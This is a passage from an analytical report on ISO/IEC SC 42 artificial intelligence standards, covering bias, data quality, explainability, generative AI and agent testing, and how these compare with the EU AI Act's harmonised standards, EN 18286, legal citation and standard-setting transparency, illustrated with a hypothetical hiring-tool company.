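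Another metric in the report, *demographic parity*, compares the share of each group that the tool shortlists. Here it is 20% in both, so the tool looks perfectly fair by this measure. But a tool that shortlisted only suitable people, and the same share of them in each group, would pick more applicants with gaps than without and so fail demographic parity. Larkfield therefore has to decide what it means by fairness before it can measure it. The recruiters' judgments may also be biased, which would make the 60% and 40% figures unreliable.

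ISO/IEC TS 12791, a Technical Specification from 2024, adds techniques for reducing bias at each stage of a system's life. Larkfield might give more weight in its training data to successful applicants with gaps, change how the model learns, or adjust the scores afterwards. The specification covers only classification, which sorts cases into categories, and regression, which predicts a number. It would help with Larkfield's scores, but much less with a chatbot that writes colder rejection letters to some applicants than to others.

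### Data

Many of Larkfield's problems began with its training data. The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality has six parts:

- Part 1 explains the concepts and how the other parts fit together.
- Part 2 provides a model of data quality, with measures and advice on reporting them. If 900 of Larkfield's 1,000 CV records include a full work history, for example, that field is 90% complete.
- Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, while leaving the detailed process, methods and metrics to the organisation.
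- Part 4 describes common processes for preparing and evaluating data, including how to organise labelling for supervised learning.
- Part 5 is for boards and other governing bodies that oversee this work.
- Part 6 provides a framework for presenting data quality visually.

These documents would help Larkfield find missing work histories and careless labels. They would not by themselves solve the career-gap problem, because complete and accurate data can still record unfair decisions. Larkfield would also need the bias documents and someone who knew to look for the problem.

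### Trust, ethics, transparency and life cycle

Five further documents deal with broader subjects:

| Document | Year | Type | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | 2020 | Technical Report | Surveys threats to trustworthy AI and ways to reduce them |
| ISO/IEC TR 24368 | 2022 | Technical Report | Introduces ethical and societal concerns without advocating a set of values |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | 2025 | International Standard | Classifies the information that different people may need about an AI system |
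| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | 2025 | Technical Specification | Describes methods for explaining what models and systems do, and when each applies |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | 2023 | International Standard | Adapts established software and systems processes to the life cycle of AI systems |

TR 24028 leaves levels of trustworthiness out of its scope, so a company can't correctly claim to have reached a certain level under it. In the draft on statistical methods, ISO/IEC warn that an explanation applies to one input at a time and can vary widely between inputs. People also interpret explanations subjectively, and generalising from them amplifies this bias. If Larkfield's tool gave a good reason for rejecting one applicant, that would be weak evidence about how it treated the other 199.

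### General-purpose models and agents

SC 42 planned much of this work before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and large language models came into wide use. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), in October 2019 delegates agreed to ballot the standard on formal methods. They began work on functional safety in April 2020, then agreed to ballots on explainability in October 2020, controllability in April 2021 and bias treatment in October 2021.

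The guidance's age matters little for a tool like Larkfield's, which still sorts people into two groups, but the guidance is harder to apply to general-purpose models. ISO/IEC explain that a developer needs to know what output to expect in order to use a stability criterion, but a chatbot can answer the same question well in many different ways. It is also harder to measure how much an input has changed. Moving a number by 0.1 is a small change, whereas adding the word "not" to a prompt may rightly reverse the answer. ISO/IEC suggest describing a language task partly by its maximum sentence length, but a developer can learn almost nothing from that about what people will ask.

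The data standards work best for an organisation that can inspect its data. A company that builds a product on another firm's model usually can't see the data used to train that model. It can check any data it adds and the finished product, but it has to trust the other firm for the rest.

The robustness series' closest concept for agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves, is *reachability*. This means whether a system can get into a particular set of states, such as having deleted a customer's files. ISO/IEC advise using statistical methods to test reachability only when the range of outputs is small enough, and warn that testers may miss dangerous sequences and find it hard to estimate how likely those are. The advice is sensible, but it rules out these methods for most of the agents that people now want to test. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps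 has 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences.

SC 42 has started to fill the gaps. These were its most relevant projects in ISO's list of June 2026:

| Project | Subject | Stage in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments to ISO/IEC 22989 and 23053 | Generative AI in the vocabulary and the machine learning framework | Draft amendments, voting closed |
| TS 25568 | Risks in generative AI systems | Committee draft, open for comment |
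| ISO/IEC 25590 | Quality of generative AI's output | Registered project, before committee draft |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation of AI systems | Draft specification, at the approval stage |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Registered project, before committee draft |
| TS 42119-8 | Assessing systems that turn text prompts into text | Registered project, before committee draft |

The last three belong to a series on testing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, the part published in November 2025, applies an established set of software testing standards to AI. It bases the choice of tests for a system on that system's risks.

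In *red teaming*, testers act like adversaries and try to make a system misbehave. The planned specification will cover how to identify risks and how to plan and carry out a red teaming exercise. It entered its current stage on 15 April 2025 and was still there 14 months later. Singapore proposed the related project on text systems, which SC 42 considered at its April 2026 meeting in Singapore, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). As ISO/IEC describe it, the project's scope treats safety as part of quality. The project builds on the red teaming specification and on a standard for evaluating language systems, both of which were unfinished in June 2026.

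None of the project titles mentions agents. Work on agents could still appear under a broader title, and two documents awaiting final approval in June, on logging and on human oversight, would be useful for supervising them. But SC 42 has no standard written specifically for testing an agent before a company gives it access to a payment system.

Still, there is a good case for keeping the standards general. The *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) presents the committee's general documents as a platform on which specialists in health, finance and other fields can build. The committee's timetable is another reason, since a standard that takes three years to write would be out of date on publication if it described the weaknesses of a particular model. Advice to set thresholds in advance, or to keep test data separate from training data, is as useful for a language model as it was for an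 image classifier.

General advice makes results harder to compare, though. Two laboratories could follow the same guidance on red teaming and both report that they found nothing serious, even if one gave its testers two days and the other two months. SC 42 could reduce this problem without tying its standards to particular models. ISO and IEC already require anyone comparing the stability of neural networks to use the same task, domain and objective. A similar rule for red teaming could require laboratories to report how long the testers worked, what access they had and which safeguards were switched on.

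## Do SC 42's standards satisfy the EU AI Act?

A company can follow SC 42's standards and still break the EU AI Act. The European Commission has judged ISO/IEC 42001, the committee's best-known standard, unsuitable for meeting the Act's rules on quality management, and European standards bodies have written their own standard for that purpose. Other SC 42 documents have become European standards, but that alone gives them no special legal status.

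### How a standard gains legal effect

Most of the Act's duties apply to *high-risk* AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Hiring tools are among them, so Larkfield would have these duties if it sold its CV tool in the EU. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires a quality management system, and Article 43 requires a conformity assessment before sale. Most providers, including Larkfield, can carry out this assessment themselves.

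The Act leaves much of the detail to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. In May 2023 the Commission sent such a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of Europe's national standards bodies. It issued a new version of the request in 2025, after the Act had become law. JTC 21, the joint AI committee that the two associations set up in June 2021, drafts the standards.

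The European Commission described the rest of the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A draft goes to a public enquiry, and then the national members vote on it. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

This citation gives the standard its legal effect. A provider that meets a cited standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities must presume it meets the legal duties the standard covers. If Larkfield followed a cited standard on human oversight, an authority that thought its oversight inadequate would have to show why. Without a cited standard, Larkfield would have to justify its own method. Providers can choose whether to follow a standard, but they must meet the legal duties either way.

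### Adoption without citation

ISO and CEN coordinate their work under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, and IEC and CENELEC have a similar agreement. JTC 21 can adopt a finished SC 42 text unchanged. The two committees can also develop a text together, with one leading and members on both sides voting.

European standards bodies often adopt international standards in other fields. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The agreements give priority to international work only where it meets European legal and market requirements.

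An adopted text gains the prefix EN, and the members of CEN and CENELEC must publish it as a national standard. It gives a presumption of conformity only if the Commission also cites it. CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026, a month after the Commission told the Ombudsman that the standard was unsuitable for Article 17. A supplier that advertises compliance with "EN ISO/IEC 42001" is therefore naming a real European standard, but customers shouldn't take the claim as evidence of compliance with the Act.

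### Two meanings of risk

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, compared the available international standards with the Act while legislators were still negotiating it. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that the standards partly covered the Act's requirements and that planned European projects would fill many of the gaps. The following year, JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* identified a more basic problem. ISO and IEC's work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the people whom AI may harm.

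The difference starts with the definition of risk. ISO 31000, and so ISO/IEC 23894, defines it in relation to an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

Suppose Larkfield's tool wrongly rejects 30 suitable applicants a year because of career gaps. The firm expects this to cost it €10,000 a year in complaints and lost customers, while fixing the tool would cost €50,000 a year. If Larkfield's objectives are purely commercial, ISO 31000 allows it to accept the risk and save €40,000 a year. Under the Act's definition, the risk is the harm to the 30 applicants, which the firm's saving does not reduce.

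Under ISO/IEC 42001, Larkfield would also have to assess the consequences for the 30 applicants, but the standard does not require it to put their interests before its own objectives. The Commission found "foundational differences" between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the standard deals with organisations and their processes, whereas the Act deals with products.

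Another problem with ISO/IEC 23894 is that it contains only guidance. The JRC explains that such documents cannot give a presumption of conformity because they set no requirements.

JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The same newsletter (2026) says JTC 21's draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, covers health, safety and fundamental rights, with explicit attention to vulnerable people.

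However, the draft shares a weakness with ISO/IEC 42001, because it lets firms decide how much risk is acceptable. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document specifies no acceptable levels. A firm that set a lenient limit would at least have to defend it in terms of harm to people, which is an improvement.

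### EN 18286, Europe's alternative to ISO/IEC 42001

Some members of JTC 21 wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the pressure to do so came from the United States and large technology companies. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the subject line by line and follow international standards only where they fitted. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by Adam Leon Smith, reports that the Commission's AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act.

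The resulting draft went to public enquiry in October 2025. The approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry for *EN 18286* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's database entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the formal adoption to 12 July. The Commission then cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026.

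The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. It notes that ISO 9001's concept of quality also includes customers' expectations. This matters for Larkfield because its customers, who are employers, might be happy with a fast tool that wrongly rejects people with career gaps. Under the European definition, that tool would still be of poor quality.

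BSI (2026) compared what Article 17 needs with what ISO/IEC 42001 provides. These are three of the differences, with the consequences for Larkfield:

| Subject | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 | What changes for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for the process, with controls that a firm can select | It needs evidence about the CV tool itself |
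| Monitoring after sale | Monitoring of the system on the market | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | It has to follow how the tool works for employers and applicants |
| Serious incidents | Reporting to the authorities | No equivalent, according to BSI | It may have to report unlawful discrimination |

BSI's entry for incidents is slightly harsh, because Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 does include a control on planning how to tell users about incidents. But a firm can omit that control if it can justify doing so, and telling an employer about a fault is different from telling a regulator. The European draft uses the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights.

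A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 would not have to start again, because the draft overlaps with it. The draft takes many of its management terms from ISO and IEC's common rules, and an annex matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. BSI also presents the two standards as complementary, though it has a commercial reason to do so because it certifies firms against ISO/IEC 42001.

EN 18286 has a narrower legal effect than a reader might expect from its title. In its request for standards, the European Commission says the Act's presumption of conformity covers Articles 9 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17. Smith wrote only that citation would "hopefully" bring a presumption for Article 17, so a careful provider would read the terms of the citation. Even with that presumption, Larkfield would have to show separately that its data, human oversight and accuracy meet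 the Act.

### Which SC 42 documents Europe uses

By June 2025 Europe had adopted at least six SC 42 documents, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025):

- ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary;
- ISO/IEC 23053, the framework for machine learning;
- ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on risk management;
- ISO/IEC 25059, a model for describing the quality of AI systems;
- ISO/IEC TR 24027, on measuring bias;
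- ISO/IEC TS 12791, on reducing bias.

ISO/IEC 42001 followed in 2026. These standards can help a provider work towards compliance, but their adoption does not create a presumption of conformity. Even SC 42's vocabulary has limited authority in Europe. The draft of EN 18286 takes its definition of "AI system" from the Act rather than from ISO/IEC 22989, which was already a European standard. The Act's definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, so a set of hand-written rules that counts as AI for SC 42 may fall outside the Act.

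ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies information about AI systems, is more likely to support a legal requirement. In 2024 the JRC thought it could be a solid foundation for Article 13, on transparency, if the final version covered risks to individuals and society. Europe would still need to add requirements about what providers must disclose and how clearly. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, could similarly support Article 12, on record keeping, but it was still awaiting final approval in June 2026.

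China has claimed that EU bodies took up ISO/IEC 5259-4, the standard on preparing data. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, an official website on quality and standards, lists the ISO/IEC 5259 series in its overview of standards for the Act, which gives some support to a modest version of the claim. However, being listed there or adopted by CEN would not give the standard legal force. In February 2026 the Commission said that it had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the Act. CEN and CENELEC had also published their own technical report on data governance and quality for the European context, CEN/CLC/TR 18115.

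### Why the Act's dates moved

The Commission originally wanted the harmonised standards in 2025. In October of that year, the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the last quarter of 2026. It called the decision exceptional and defended it as balancing timely delivery with inclusiveness, since the working groups would still receive the drafts for final comments.

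That target was already too late for the Act's first deadline. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

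When the European Commission (2025) proposed changing the Act, its reasons included the lack of harmonised standards, missing guidance, and delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that assess conformity. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 probably contributed to the postponement, but it affected only one of many standards. The JRC had reported in 2024 that experts struggled to agree even on the scope of new projects.

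Under the original timetable, Larkfield would have had almost no time to prepare. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented the new standard on 30 July, three days before the duties for hiring tools would have begun.

### Who writes the European standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Of these, 55% worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 people came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

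The count relies on what people say about themselves online, and the Commission put the total number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the share working for companies or consultancies would be 39% if none of the missing 57 did, and 68% if all of them did. The Commission's own statements also differ. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025), the Commission acknowledged that industry supplied most participants. A year later it cited a survey by JTC 21's inclusiveness group, begun in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. Some of the difference may come from how each source classified consultants.

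A headcount misses much of companies' influence. National delegations cast the votes, and Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three of them, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Delegation heads must present the position their national committee agreed, though one company may have staff on several of these committees, as happens in SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory also found company employees, including people from Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA, leading working groups in SC 42. Of seven ISO/IEC standards on JTC 21's list with a named editor, six had an editor from a company.

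The European Commission replies that standards need technical knowledge from industry, and that companies are their main users. A representative of small businesses leads the working group for standards on risk and quality management, including EN 18286. The EU also gives about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standardisation. However, the money covers all subjects, not only AI, and the organisations have no vote. One of them, the consumer body ANEC, contributed to EN 18286 and welcomed it as a stronger safeguard for consumers, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

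Critics also object to the kind of question these committees have to answer. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. For the AI Act, experts must also decide what counts as adequate protection against discrimination. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, opposes letting standards bodies define ethical values or fundamental rights. The Commission answers that it reviews every standard before citing it, and that member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. These checks are useful against a standard that contradicts the Act, but weaker where the Act is vague, as it is about how much risk is acceptable. The draft standard on risk management leaves that decision to companies.

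### Who can read them

Standards bodies, including ISO and IEC, earn money by selling their texts. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, requested access to harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. In March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing them because harmonised standards form part of EU law. It did not decide whether copyright can cover such standards.

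The European Commission says the ruling applies to a standard only once the Official Journal has cited it. EN 18286 should therefore now be available on request, but JTC 21's drafts and minutes are not. The Commission argues that releasing these would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. ISO and IEC have since sued the Commission over its release of European standards based on their texts. If they lose, Europeans could obtain free copies of every SC 42 document that the Commission cites.

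CEN and CENELEC point out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and that they have done more than usual to explain their AI work, with a website and a regular newsletter. But under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal who else took part or who they work for. The Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. It rejects applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to these experts, because the rules would exclude AI companies. That is a fair reason not to ban experts from those companies, but publishing experts' affiliations would not exclude anyone.

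Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. In April 2026, Anjinho (2026) asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies. In her decision of 25 November, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added several suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

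The suggestions do not bind the Commission. New legislation could go further, and in 2026 the Commission proposed replacing Regulation 1025/2012, which governs how it requests and reviews harmonised standards. BEUC had already called for that regulation to recognise such standards as part of EU law.
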